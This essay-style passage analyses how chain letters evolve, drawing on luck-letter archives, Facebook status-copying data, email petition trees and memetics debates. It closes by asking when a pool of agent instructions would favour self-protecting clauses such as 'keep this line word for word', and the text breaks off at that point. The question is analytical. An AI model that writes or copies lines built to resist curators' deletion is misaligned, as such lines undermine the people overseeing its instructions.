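A rider is a feature that becomes common only because it appears in the same text as a feature that spreads well. "St. Jude" is a likely example. The name was already on the letter when somebody added the car story, and nearly all later letters with the story include the name. VanArsdale guesses that the name helped the letters spread a little, if at all.

Photocopying made riders especially common. He calculates that one new version with a weekly gain of 20% and no retyping for 13 generations would produce 1,184 identical letters. Every misspelling on the original page would have spread along with the persuasive clause. Conversely, a line that won over a few more readers could still disappear if a different letter with a stronger line replaced the letter it was on.

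Some riders probably made letters less likely to spread. In 1974 and 1975 the most common luck letters were a type with the lottery story above the death story, and many told readers to write "F.E.G.E." on the envelope instead of using a stamp. VanArsdale suspects this was a garbled version of "F.M.B.H.", for "Free Matter for the Blind and Handicapped", which somebody may once have used to avoid paying postage. Letters without stamps seem less likely to be delivered, yet the type flourished for both years.

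The oddest rider is the surname Fairchild. In the 1970s, the man who threw the letter away and died was called Barrachilli, Rurreasville, Borracbilt or Nairchild, depending on the copy. Around 1983, the letter from which later luck letters descend happened to call him Dalan Fairchild. After that, the surname hardly changed, while the first name kept changing, becoming Bolan, Dallas, Darlene and Karen. A typist who can read only half of "Fairchild" on a faded page can still guess the rest, because it is a familiar name made of two English words. VanArsdale calls such text self-correcting.

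The name "Fairchild" did not lead anyone to make copies. Its only advantage was that it stayed intact when copied, and it became common because it was in a letter that spread for other reasons. If that letter had contained "Rurreasville" instead, that name would have become common, until typists garbled it.

### Keeping a letter and copying it

The Letters from Heaven gave people a reason to keep them. Many copies promised prosperity to the house where they were kept, and some promised to protect whoever carried them from a long list of weapons. In the story attached to one version, a Count Philip of Flanders was unable to execute a prisoner who had a copy hidden on him. In 1968 a newspaper reported that a man had sent copies of another version to soldiers, all of whom had come home unharmed. People made new copies because the text asked readers to "publish" it and because friends and relatives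 wanted the same protection.

Luck letters, by contrast, came to include an instruction to get rid of the page, and from 1940 onwards the main line of them always had one. A 1927 letter known as the Flanders chain warned readers not to lose it, "as you will have BAD LUCK", but ended "DO NOT KEEP IT IN THE HOUSE". The two instructions are compatible because the reader needed the letter to make copies, but once those were ready, keeping it did nothing to spread it. In many letters the reader's own page also counted towards the quota ("Send this copy and four others"), so passing it on left one fewer copy to write.

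The penalties in the stories fit this short period of usefulness. VanArsdale noticed that people who are late in copying the letter lose a job or some money, but rarely die. People die when they make copying impossible, as Barrachilli does by throwing the letter away and a woman in a 1984 letter from Mexico does by losing her copy. Mockery can also bring death, presumably because it can spread from one reader to the next. In a 1949 letter, a detective who laughs at the chain is killed in an accident.

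Letter writers didn't need to invent deaths that followed throwing a letter away, because some would happen by chance. VanArsdale estimates that 250 million English-speaking adults each threw away about six Death-Lottery letters in disbelief over 25 years, or 1.5 billion letters in total. An American's chance of dying on any given day was about 0.000024, so about 36,000 people would have died on exactly the ninth day after throwing a letter away.

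It is less clear that these stories got more people to keep the letter. Around 1981, copyists cut the unbeliever's death from letters titled with a verse about "believing", and letters with that title soon disappeared. VanArsdale thinks the cut may have been one reason, but his archive has only five letters with the title, and new titles were appearing at the same time. Two of the 33 letters in Bennett's collection were also still going around without a death in them.

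### Accident and design

According to VanArsdale, few of the successful deliberate edits worked as the editor intended. In 1959 the instruction to send copies to people "whom you wish good luck" became "friends you think need good luck". The editor probably meant this kindly, but the change directed letters to people who were ill, out of work or otherwise desperate, and who were therefore more likely to take the promises and threats seriously.

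Some successful clauses may have started as copying errors. He suggests that the quota of 24 in Latin American letters arose when a copyist turned the deadline "within 24 hours" into 24 copies. By contrast, he thinks that one clever hoaxer composed the car story, which repeats the phrase about the 96 hours from earlier in the letter.

In some cases in between, even the full text doesn't settle the matter. A 1952 luck letter asked for five copies, the same number as Send-a-Dime, and promised that luck would come "by mail". It described two generals who each received $1,600, close to the $1,562.50 that Send-a-Dime promised. VanArsdale proposes that a promoter wrote it to follow a money letter to the same addresses, so that frightened readers would join the scheme. But he admits that the letter could have spread without a promoter. If copyists were producing thousands of variants, the ones that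 happened to appeal to players of money games would have spread among those players anyway.

This points to a weakness in all his explanations. He looked for them after he knew which letters had succeeded, and he can suggest a reason for every success, often several, as with the car. By his own account, people made thousands of substantial changes every year, and nearly all vanished without reaching a collector. Without the failed versions, nobody can check whether mentioning a lottery or threatening the family would have predicted which letters succeeded.

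Someone could have answered this question by mailing two versions of a letter that differed in one clause and counting the copies each produced, but VanArsdale reports no such experiment. He suggests indirect tests, such as checking whether luck letters were more common in states with lotteries, or in the winter months when magazine companies were promoting their sweepstakes. March is a peak month in his archive, but he doesn't treat this as evidence because he acquired the letters unevenly.

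### Immunization and the end of paper luck letters

The same immunization that stops an old letter also limits a new one. As a letter reaches more people, more of its copies go to readers who have already sent theirs. VanArsdale thinks this explains why claims to have gone "around the world" became nearly universal after about 1910. Readers who saw them may have posted copies to distant friends, in places where few people had seen the letter. Immunization would also explain why letters aimed at one group did badly. During the craze of 1935, some versions were only for people called Smith or Johnson, and these must soon have run out of new readers.

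Two competing versions can also both survive if they appeal to different audiences. The "Kiss" and "Love" titles of 1983 circulated side by side for more than ten years, although the One-in-a-Hundred Rule implies that one should have eliminated the other. VanArsdale supposes that they appealed to different people, perhaps the young and the old or women and men. The car story later took over the Love letters but did not affect the Kiss letters, which suggests that he is right about separate audiences, though it doesn't show who they were.

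Then nearly all paper luck letters disappeared. VanArsdale collected 20 from 1996, nine from 1997, three from 1998 and one from 1999. Eight more turned up between 2000 and 2008, and none in the next three years. Part of the drop is due to changes in collection, because folklorists began sending him letters in large numbers only in 1995 and he searched less after 1997. He argues that he would still have found many more if circulation had been even a tenth of its earlier level.

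A small drop in compliance would have been enough to cause this. If four readers in a hundred complied instead of five, the reproduction number would be 0.8, and 1.3 million letters would fall to about a dozen within a year. The actual decline was slower, from 20 letters to three in two years. That corresponds to a reproduction number of about 0.98, or roughly one fewer complier in every thousand readers.

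VanArsdale blames the internet for the decline of paper luck letters, for three reasons. Luck letters sent by email made people less susceptible to paper ones. Some people who received a paper letter sent it on by email, which was free. And anyone who typed a sentence from the letter into a search engine would find strangers making fun of it. Clergy and newspapers had condemned luck letters for most of a century with little effect, but readers rarely saw that criticism while deciding whether to make copies.

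Only the first of his explanations is on record as having been tested with a prediction. He quotes a June 1995 forecast, based on that explanation, that luck letters would "totally disappear from the US mail by the year 2000".

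## Does online copying data show the same advantage?

VanArsdale worked from 570 dated luck letters and saw almost none of the versions that failed. Facebook's records from 2009 to 2011 are far more complete. The site had no "Share" button yet, so anyone who wanted to pass on a friend's message had to copy and repost it. Many messages therefore included a request to do so, which makes them chain letters by VanArsdale's definition.

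*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,087 of these texts through more than 460 million copies. Two of the four researchers worked at Facebook. They could see who was friends with whom and what each person had posted, so they could count unpopular versions of a text as well as popular ones.

### Tracing a copied status

One text began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it as their status for the rest of the day. People posted one early wording more than 470,000 times. Another 60,000 copies began with "thinks that", so that the user's name and the post formed a sentence, and some used "the next 24 hours" instead of the rest of the day.

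To find the parent of each post, the researchers looked at what the user's friends had posted earlier and picked the post with the closest wording, or the most recent one if several tied. A post that matched a friend's exactly counted as a faithful copy, and any other counted as a mutation. For the health care text, the mutation rate was 11%.

People changed the beginning and end of a text more often than the middle. Four words from the middle of a text's most popular version also appeared in 70% of its other versions, but the first four words appeared in only 59% and the last four in 50%. Some people probably missed a few words when selecting the text, and others typed something before or after it.

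### How much would luck explain?

Some versions were far more popular than others, and the researchers checked how much of this difference could arise if no version had an advantage. They used the Yule process, a model from the 1920s that starts with a single copy of a text. Every existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one, and a fixed share of new copies contain a change. A version that already has many copies therefore gains new ones faster, even though no reader prefers it.

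When changes are rare, the model predicts that a version has exactly y copies with probability 1/(y(y+1)). Half of all versions would have one copy, a sixth would have two, and one in a hundred would have 100 or more. This is roughly a power law with an exponent of 2. In the data, the exponent averaged 1.99 across the 435 texts with more than 10,000 versions each. So a wording with 470,000 copies need not be more persuasive than one with a few.

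Adamic and colleagues conclude that most changes made no difference to how often people copied a text, though they acknowledge that other processes can produce the same curve. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) objects that Adamic and colleagues considered the Yule model only at very low and very high mutation rates. This is true of their formulas, but they also simulated the model across the whole range of mutation rates.

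The researchers found no sign that a text on Facebook settled on one best wording, so the kind of capture VanArsdale found among luck letters seems not to have been common there.

### Phrases that went with more copies

Some phrases did seem to help. For each four-word sequence, the researchers looked at texts in which 5% to 95% of the versions contained it. They divided the average number of copies of the versions with the sequence by the average for versions of the same text without it. A ratio of 2 means versions with the sequence had twice as many copies on average. The table gives some of the highest ratios among sequences that occurred in at least 20 texts.

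| Sequence | Ratio | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| see how many people | 2.85 | 25 |
| paste if you agree | 2.84 | 25 |
| please post this as | 2.59 | 23 |
| if you love your | 2.00 | 21 |
| status for at least | 1.99 | 29 |
| post if you agree | 1.79 | 67 |
| proud to be a | 1.79 | 20 |

Many of these are wordings of the copying clause, often with a condition that most readers can easily meet. The four most widespread sequences, including "copy and paste this" and "put this as your", each occurred in more than 200 texts and had ratios above 1.4. Nearly every version asked for copies in some way, because the researchers had searched for texts that did. The ratios therefore show only how different ways of asking compare, not how much a text gains from asking at all.

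The phrase "status for at least" asks readers to leave the text up for a minimum time, so it is part of a retention clause. Versions with the phrase had about twice as many copies as versions without it. A status that stays up longer can reach more friends, which would explain the result, but the researchers did not measure how long people left the texts up.

Another successful pattern was a dare, in which the writer claims that 95% of readers won't copy the text but the good 5% will. The pattern "won't … will" appeared in 144 texts. Versions with it averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 for versions overall. In 102 of the 144 texts, the person who introduced the dare had already used it in another text or had a friend who had done so. This suggests that people carried it from one text to another, as luck-letter copyists did with titles. The evidence is limited because we don't know how many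 Facebook users in general had a friend who had posted the dare, and for such a common phrase the number could be high.

People sometimes joined two whole texts. Someone combined a text against bullying with a hoax about a seven-year-old girl with cancer, and others made more than 10,000 exact copies of the result. By then the anti-bullying half contained a garbled dare, with a bet that 88% of readers wouldn't repost it and praise for "the other 22".

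### How far to trust the ratios

These ratios are better evidence of a copying advantage than a clause's success in a single line of letters. A phrase associated with extra copies in 25 unrelated texts can't have spread just because it happened to be in one text that was copied a lot, as the surname Fairchild did.

Still, nobody assigned the phrases at random. Early versions have more time to collect copies, so a phrase from the original wording could have a high ratio without persuading anyone. People who wrote a clear request may also have had more friends. The table also shows the highest ratios from a very large number of sequences, without margins of error, so luck probably inflated some of them.

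A phrase could also produce a ratio of 2 without making readers twice as likely to copy. If it raised a version's growth by only 3.5% per generation, that version would have twice as many copies as its rival after 20 generations. The Facebook ratios are therefore compatible with an advantage much smaller than the one extra reader in a hundred that VanArsdale used in his calculation for paper letters.

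The study does support two of his other assumptions. One is immunization, since only 4.36% of posts of the health care text came from people who had posted some version of it before. The other is that competing versions can appeal to different audiences. People who posted the health care wording averaged −0.87 on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), compared with 0.88 for those who posted a version blaming government for deaths and 0.22 for those who posted a joke version about beer.

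### Petitions with the names left on

Each copy of an email petition listed the people it had passed through, because each signer added a name to the bottom of the list before forwarding it. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, searched mailing-list archives for a petition against the invasion of Iraq that circulated in 2002 and 2003. They found 637 copies with different lists and combined the lists to reconstruct the tree of who had received the petition from whom. Some people had reordered names, duplicated blocks of them or added politicians' names, so where links didn't fit a tree, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg dropped the ones found in the fewest copies.

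The resulting tree had 18,119 signers and was very long and thin. The median signer was 288 steps from the start, no more than 82 signers were the same number of steps from the start, and 94% of signers had exactly one visible successor. An earlier petition in support of American public radio had a similar shape.

This was a surprise, because an email that people forward to many friends should fan out quickly. When Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg simulated this on a network of 4.4 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal, the median signer was only five steps from the start and the widest step had 9,625 people. They could reproduce the real shape by also assuming that people responded after widely varying delays and that about 95% of participants replied to everyone on the email instead of forwarding it to their own friends. A group of friends would then add their names one after another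 to a single list.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Using selection bias to explain the observed structure of Internet diffusions*, reproduced the shape without delays, group replies or a social network. They used a Galton–Watson process, in which every signer has a random number of successors, independently of everyone else. In their model, each signer sends the petition to 30 new people, who each sign with a probability of about one in 30. This gives a reproduction number of 0.9996 new signers per signer.

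They next imitated the way researchers find petitions. They had about 70 signers in each simulated tree post their copies, then removed everyone who wasn't listed on a posted copy. They kept only trees with 2,442 to 3,250 remaining signers, where the lower limit was the size of one part of the public radio tree. The 10,000 trees they kept closely matched the real one. A signer with several successors usually appeared to have only one, because only one of the branches led to a posted copy.

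In *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Liben-Nowell then proved that this happens to almost any tree. If few enough people post their copies, and no signer has too many successors, nearly all visible signers will have exactly one visible successor. Two of the three had proposed the group-reply explanation, and their proof shows that the tree's single-file appearance is poor evidence for it. The long paths were real, though, because each list records an actual sequence of signers.

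They also estimated how much of the Iraq tree was missing. The last signer on each visible branch is known only because he or she posted a copy, so including these people would overstate how often signers post. The researchers therefore counted only the 17,562 signers further up the branches, of whom 63 (0.36%) had posted. Dividing all 620 people who posted by this rate gives about 173,000 signers, nearly ten times as many as in the reconstructed tree. In a sample of 147 petition emails, the average sender wrote to about 20 addresses, which implies roughly 3.5 million emails.

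The estimate assumes that people decided independently whether to post. Chierichetti and colleagues doubt this, because someone who sees a friend send the petition to a public mailing list may well send it there too. The posting rate was 0.90% among signers within ten steps of the end of a branch and 0.12% among the rest. With the lower rate, the same division would give about 500,000 signers.

### Counting the failures

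Most petitions in Golub and Jackson's simulation stayed tiny, and these "have virtually no chance of being observed", according to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010). If 500 petitions had exactly the same wording and a reproduction number of exactly 1, about one would be expected to reach 173,000 signers under the standard formula for this kind of process.

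By the same mathematics, a small advantage can look enormous among the petitions that spread furthest. Suppose half of all petitions contain a line that raises the reproduction number from 0.99 to 1.00, which means one more new signer for every hundred existing ones. Among petitions that reach 2,442 signers, those with the line would outnumber the others by about two to one. Among petitions that reach 173,000, the ratio would be more than 100,000 to one. A collector who saw only the largest petitions would find the line on all of them and might think no petition could succeed without it.

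A line with no effect can be just as common among survivors. If 95% of petitions contain it at the start, about 95% of the successful ones will too. Only a comparison with the failed petitions would show that it did nothing.

The Facebook study includes some failures but not all. Nearly all the widely repeated status updates that the researchers first found contained a request to copy them. The researchers don't report how many updates with such a request got no copies, so this finding can't show how much the request helped. They then kept only texts with at least one version that reached 100 copies. Because they also had the unpopular versions of those texts, the ratios are more informative than the share of successful texts that contain a phrase.

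Messy Matters' *This is Viral* describes a Twitter study that traced more than a billion news stories, pictures and videos and found that hundreds of them, or fewer than one in a million, had gone viral. To find out which lines last in an instruction pool, researchers would likewise need data on the failures, the lines that curators deleted, as well as on the lines still in the files.

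## Can a text spread without being useful to its readers?

VanArsdale judges that chain letters replicate without helping anyone. Memetics, the study of memes, makes a similar claim about culture in general. It holds that an idea that leads people to copy it will become common whether or not it benefits them. For decades, anthropologists and psychologists have objected that people rebuild most ideas in their own heads instead of copying them. They are probably right about most of culture, but chain letters are one of the few cases where the memetic account holds up well.

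### "Copy me!"

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins named three qualities that help any replicator. Longevity is how long a copy lasts, fecundity is how fast copies lead to more copies, and copying fidelity is how closely new copies resemble old ones. A luck letter has poor longevity because it tells the reader to get rid of the page within four days, but Dawkins thought fecundity mattered far more than longevity. The quota of 20 copies provides fecundity, and a photocopier provides fidelity. Dawkins was much less sure that ordinary ideas are copied faithfully, because people change nearly everything they pass on, and his critics later based their case on this weakness.

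A meme can be "selfish" without being harmful. In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore writes that memes can be beneficial, neutral or harmful to people, and that being beneficial is only one of many ways for a meme to survive. Most other theories of cultural evolution start instead from the advantages that culture brings to the people who have it.

Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist, took up the idea in his *Scientific American* column in 1983, using examples that readers contributed. Blackmore retells the column in *The Power of the Meme Meme*. The simplest example is "Copy me!", which gives no reason to obey. Later examples add a promise ("I'll grant you three wishes") or a threat ("Say me or I'll put a curse on you"), and the last are full chain letters. Hofstadter called the request for copies the "hook" and the promise or threat the "bait".

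People repeat a joke because they enjoyed it, so it can spread with bait and no hook. Hardly anyone would obey a bare "Copy me!", which is a hook without bait. Chain letters combine the two, and the bait need not be real, because a promise of three wishes works on anyone who believes it. *Bait breakdown* (2011), a blog post on memetics, suggests dividing bait into what attracts attention, what holds it, and the pitch. In a luck letter these would be roughly the title, the testimonials and the promise of luck.

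Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, compared such texts to computer viruses. He argued that a virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and obey instructions contained in it. Cells and computers do both. Human minds copy less accurately and obey less reliably, but Dawkins thought they did both well enough, especially in childhood, for virus-like information to spread among them.

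Three years later Dawkins applied the comparison to a real chain letter. Oliver Goodenough, a law professor, had received a luck letter in Vermont on 30 March 1994. It was a Death-Lottery letter with the car story, and at the bottom, under "it works", were the words "St. Jude". In *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, a letter to *Nature*, Goodenough and Dawkins (1994) presented it as a virus of the mind. They named the virus after the words "St. Jude", which were probably a rider.

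### Four stages

Francis Heylighen, in *What makes a meme successful?*, breaks the process into steps. A person has to notice, understand and accept an idea (assimilation), keep it in memory (retention), put it into words or actions that others can perceive (expression), and get the result to other people (transmission). He writes the fitness of a meme m, the average number of copies in one generation for each copy in the generation before, as a product:

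F(m) = A(m) × R(m) × E(m) × T(m)

A is the share of encounters that lead to assimilation, and R is the share of assimilated memes that people retain, so neither can exceed 1. E is how many times someone expresses a retained meme, and T is how many copies of each expression reach potential new hosts. E and T have no upper limit. If any factor is zero, the meme dies out, however high the others are.

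For chain letters, F is the reproduction number. In an invented example, 25 of every 100 people who open a luck letter take it seriously (A = 0.25). Ten of those 25 still remember it a few days later (R = 0.4), five of the ten make copies (E = 0.5), and each of the five posts 20 (T = 20). F is then 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 20, or 1.0. If a new line raised R to 0.48, twelve people would remember the letter, six would make copies, and F would be 1.2. A line that raised A or E by a fifth would have the same effect on F, which is one reason it is hard to tell from circulation alone what a successful clause did.

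Most parts of a luck letter can be placed in one stage:

| Stage | What has to happen | Parts of the letter that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | The reader opens the page, reads it and takes it seriously | The title; "Do not send money"; the officer and the general; "It works" |
| Retention | The reader keeps the page and remembers the task | The deadline; the date of receipt; Brandt, who mislaid his letter; the death of the man who threw his away |
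| Expression | The reader makes copies | The promise of luck, especially with "provided you in turn send it back out"; the losses of people who broke the chain |
| Transmission | Legible copies reach new people | The quota of 20; the advice to choose people who need luck; the car story, with its retyped letter |

The copying clause belongs in both of the last two rows, and Heylighen's term for such a demand, "proselytism", also covers both stages. Heylighen uses "retention" to mean retention in human memory. A chain letter is preserved largely on paper, so VanArsdale's use of the word for a page that stays intact and available is more practical here.

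Proselytism is one of four criteria that depend only on the meme's own structure. Another is self-justification, where the parts of a meme support each other. For example, the story of a man who lost his winnings makes the story of a man who kept his more believable. A third is self-reinforcement, where the meme leads people to rehearse it. An 1898 prayer to St Joseph in VanArsdale's archive includes instructions to write five copies and then repeat the prayer for nine days. The last is intolerance, where a meme keeps its rivals out. Luck letters have no clause that does this, although immunization has much the same effect.

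Usefulness is on Heylighen's list too, mainly because people remember what they use. His theory implies that successful memes can be useful, but that a meme can also make up for a low score on usefulness with a high score elsewhere. He admits that he has no way to calculate A, R, E or T from the criteria, and he predicts only that, other things being equal, the meme with the better score will become more common. The family tree shows that the letters that reached collectors almost always differed in several ways at once, so other things were hardly ever equal.

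### Do people copy ideas?

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber made the most serious objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that a cultural item can have many similar versions, each of which led to the next, without any of them being a copy of another. *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), a blog post that defends memes, sets out his three conditions for true replication. For B to be a replica of A:

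1. A must cause B, along with background conditions.
2. B must resemble A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B must get the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

Contagious laughter shows why Sperber needed the last condition. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. His main example is a drawing test. People draw a random squiggle badly from memory but a five-pointed star very well, because they recognise the star and draw the one they already know.

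This matters because selection needs inheritance. If somebody draws the star with one point slightly bent, the next person sees "a star" and draws a regular one, so the bend disappears, whereas a photocopier would have kept it. Each drawing in a long series may look like the one before, but no change lasts, so selection cannot act on the changes.

The blog post replies that people must have learned the star from some earlier star, so copying did take place, but long before the test. That doesn't show that the bent point was inherited. The post's stronger point is that people copy some features of a drawing, such as the use of a dark line on pale paper, even while they rebuild others. It also argues that rules of grammar meet all three conditions, though nobody teaches them to small children. But Sperber's point was that children work out the rules with the help of an inborn capacity, so the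 two sides dispute how much of the information comes from other speakers.

Other critics make the same objection. In *Inference versus imitation in cultural creation*, the anthropologist Scott Atran calls accurate transmission of cultural information "the exception, not the rule". In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) says that transmission relies mainly on abilities such as argument and selective trust, which may not have evolved to copy information faithfully.

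None of this rules out chain letters. Sperber gave them as an example of what Dawkins's definition describes, but he objects to the idea that the rest of culture works the same way. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), he says that communication "is not a xerox machine". People copied the Death-Lottery letter on photocopiers for most of its life, and a photocopy meets all three of his conditions.

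Retyped letters are partly copied and partly reconstructed. A typist takes nearly all the words from the page, but she corrects spelling mistakes from her own knowledge. When the page is faded, she also guesses, so part of a self-correcting name such as Fairchild may come from her rather than the page. The friend who insisted that "Gene Wall" should be General Walsh was also reconstructing the text from something he already knew.

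### Attraction and selection

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) argues that traditions last because people tend to rebuild ideas in similar ways. Cultural attraction is their term for this tendency of ideas to drift toward forms that minds find easy or likely. When a child learns the word "red", for example, her colour vision draws her toward the same central red as everyone else. She doesn't treat the first red thing she sees as the standard or average all of them, so the meaning stays stable although nobody copied it exactly.

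They illustrate the idea with a table of "impacts", which give the average number of items of each type that one existing item adds at the next step. Their example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin. Each "dar-ta" leads to five more utterances of "dar-ta" and also four of "day-ta", because "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better. Each "day-ta" leads to five of its own kind and only 0.1 of the other. The two pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so selection between them would change nothing. But conversion favours "day-ta". If there are x utterances of "day-ta" for each "dar-ta", the ratio at the next step is

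(4 + 5x) / (5 + 0.1x)

It stops changing when x² = 40, so x is about 6.3. "Day-ta" then ends up with 86% of utterances, even if it starts with almost none.

Selection is the special case in which types differ only in how fast they reproduce, and conversion between them is negligible. Photocopied luck letters are close to this case. Letters with the "It works" postscript led to more letters with the postscript, and readers very rarely turned one kind of letter into the other, so the memetic account describes their spread well.

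Claidière and colleagues count selection as one form of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, object that "attraction" then covers any change with a direction, which is what people already mean by cultural evolution. They would use the word only for changes that people make to an idea while passing it on. This definition seems more useful because it lets researchers ask how much of a change came from selection and how much from attraction.

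Acerbi and Mesoudi also describe a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who argued that selection does not need exact copying. In the model, people's beliefs about the moon range from "it has feelings and intentions" to "it is a big rock". Beliefs in between are less coherent, so people who hear one drift toward the nearer extreme. Nobody copies precisely, but if people who think the moon is a rock are slightly more successful, and others are therefore more likely to learn from them, the whole population comes to believe it is a rock. This happens even if the pull toward the other extreme is much stronger. Because people always drift to one of two positions, the two beliefs behave like distinct types that people pass on intact.

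Claidière and Sperber found two weak assumptions in the model. The first is that the favoured belief lies exactly at one of the extremes. If people preferred to learn from someone with a mixed view, the population would still end up at an extreme, but which one would depend on both attraction and selection. The second is that people who come near an extreme cannot escape it. If some can, the outcome depends on how strong attraction is compared with selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this more convincing than the original result, but they think only experiments can decide how much each process matters.

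Acerbi and Mesoudi know of one experiment that directly compared the effect of people changing stories with the effect of people choosing which ones to pass on. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas passed stories with more and less disgusting material along chains of people. In one version, each person read a story and retold it from memory, and the disgusting parts survived better. In the other, people couldn't change the stories and only chose whether to read them and pass them on. The disgusting stories again survived better, and this time the mild material had vanished completely by the end of the chains. Acerbi and Mesoudi conclude that people's choices had the larger effect, although the comparison is rough because the two versions used different procedures.

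The answer can also depend on the size of the unit a researcher follows. The wording of *Cinderella* changes with each telling, while the plot about the stepmother and the prince stays the same. The story therefore looks rebuilt to someone following its sentences but faithfully copied to someone following its plot. Luck letters are unusual because individual words and even misspellings lasted for years.

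### Is "virus" an explanation?

Some critics think memetics explains nothing because the word "meme" can be applied to anything. The anthropologist Robert Aunger complains that catch-all definitions of the word have left the subject "empirically moribund". He would reserve it for real replicators, and he adds duplication to conditions like Sperber's, so one item has to become two.

In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White quotes Blackmore's claim that memes exist "by definition" as long as people imitate each other and pass on "information of some kind". He points out that replication is supposed to mean producing perfect copies, and that she has therefore weakened the word to prove her point. He thinks memetics doesn't need perfect copies, because Darwinian explanations work without them.

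If "fit" only means "spread widely", saying that a letter spread because it was fit explains nothing. The explanation has to identify what made the letter persuasive without relying on how far it spread. Heylighen meant his criteria to make this possible, because a psychologist could measure how novel or simple a text is before anyone copies it. VanArsdale's explanations are more vulnerable to this problem than the Facebook ratios, because he found them after the letters had spread.

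The word "virus" also suggests disease. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, objects that Dawkins plays down the role of truth and logic in the survival of theories and treats people as helpless victims of doctrines Dawkins considers absurd. Dawkins listed "symptoms" of infection, such as a strong conviction that owes nothing to evidence. Percival replies that these symptoms either protect a belief rather weakly against criticism or are virtues. He adds that someone could just as well call Dawkins's own view of knowledge a mind virus.

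Percival is right that calling a belief a "virus" can't settle whether it is true. The word is less misleading for luck letters, because the dispute about them is not whether General Walsh really died after six days. *The Lifecycle of Memes* distinguishes more carefully between "symbiotic" memes, which spread mainly because they are useful, and "parasitic" ones, which compel people to spread them. It places chain letters among the most explicit parasitic memes. But "compel" is too strong, because if roughly five readers in a hundred obeyed, the rest found it easy to refuse.

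### What "not useful" means

People copied luck letters because they hoped for money, feared bad luck, or wanted to do a friend a kindness. VanArsdale thinks some also did it to show off the important names on the list of earlier senders, though nothing in the wording encouraged this. In 1995 a British doctor received a luck letter with a wad of earlier senders' memos attached. One sender had written, "I can't believe I'm doing this," but presumably even that person felt a little safer after posting the copies. So "not useful" can't mean that readers got nothing out of it.

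A better definition is that a text is useful only if its spread depends on readers getting what they copied it for. Under this definition a recipe is useful, because people stop passing it on if the cake fails. The 1974 letter was not useful, because it gave readers about four days to send their copies and promised luck within nine, so those who met the deadline had usually posted all 20 before they could notice that nothing had happened. Disappointed readers might ignore the next luck letter, but by then their copies of this one were already in the post.

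Copying the letter did relieve readers' worry, but the letter had caused that worry. The letter could also do lasting harm to people who didn't copy it. In 1985 a reader from Calgary told an advice columnist about her mother, whose husband had died shortly after she failed to send out a chain letter. The mother now felt responsible for his death, and nobody could talk her out of it.

People can also copy a text out of kindness after it has stopped helping the person it is about. In 1989 an appeal for get-well cards for Craig Shergold, a dying boy who hoped to break a world record, began to circulate by fax, email and post. By December 1990 he had received 33 million cards. He recovered, and people tried to stop the appeal, but according to VanArsdale the total has since reached hundreds of millions. The appeal spread just as well after it stopped doing what its readers wanted, because the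 people who copied it had no easy way to know.

In early charity letters, too, what lasted differed from what the author wanted. In most of them, each recipient raised a number at the top of the letter by one, and whoever reached the stated maximum was supposed to send the donation and make no more copies. VanArsdale found that a few years after such a letter started, usually only copies with a raised maximum were still going around. Copies that obeyed the original limit had ended. An appeal for used postage stamps to build a children's ward in Australia was at number 173 of 180 in 1900, and ten years later a much-altered version was at 375 of 480.

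The letters could also lose parts that had value of their own and still spread. For a believer, the 1898 prayer to St Joseph was worth saying whether or not anyone made copies, and the Leeds letter of 1906 still contained a short prayer. By 1974 the Death-Lottery letter had only the word "prayer" left, and it was one of the most widely copied texts in the country. Many real texts are partly useful to their readers, though. "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter" is pleasant advice, and some readers may have enjoyed following it.

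A text can spread without being useful to its readers, but this claim is narrower than the comparison with viruses suggests. Luck letters spread without supplying luck or money, yet they depended completely on readers who wanted those things. People would have thrown away a letter that promised something nobody cared about.

### Word-for-word copying with rare changes

Critics of memetics have shown that people don't have to copy an idea for it to last, and defenders of selection have shown that copying doesn't have to be exact. For a particular clause, though, a simple calculation shows how exact it has to be. Suppose letters with the clause produce (1 + s) times as many copies per generation as their rivals, and each new copy has a probability m of losing or garbling the clause. Relative to the rivals, the number of letters with the clause intact then changes each generation by a factor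 of

(1 + s) × (1 − m)

The clause gains ground only if its copying advantage outweighs m, the share of copies in which it is damaged. With the 20% advantage in VanArsdale's One-in-a-Hundred Rule, m has to be below about 17%. With the 11% a week estimated for the "It works" postscript, m has to be below about 10%. With an advantage of 1%, m has to be below about 1%.

Luck letters met these conditions easily. They were retyped only about once in 15 generations, so even if half the typists had ruined the postscript, the average loss would have been only about 3% per generation. The 11% mutation rate of the health care text on Facebook counted a change anywhere in the text, so any single phrase changed less often. A storyteller changes nearly every sentence, so m for any exact wording is close to 1. No exact wording can spread by selection in storytelling, although a plot might last because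 listeners tend to rebuild it in the same way.

Some changes are still necessary, because nobody would have added the postscript if every copy had been perfect. The theory therefore fits best where people or machines copy a text word for word and only occasionally edit it. The photocopied luck letter was also a good test case because selection and copying were separate. Readers chose which letters to copy out of hope or fear, and the photocopier reproduced them regardless of what they said. A language model that rewrites a note in its own words does both at once, as a storyteller does.

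## When would a pool of instructions favour clauses that protect themselves?

A plea such as "keep this line word for word" might make a curator less likely to delete the line. Such pleas wouldn't necessarily fill the pool, because agents also keep writing new lines and copying old ones. A small model with made-up rates illustrates how deletion, writing and copying combine.

### Entry, copying and deletion

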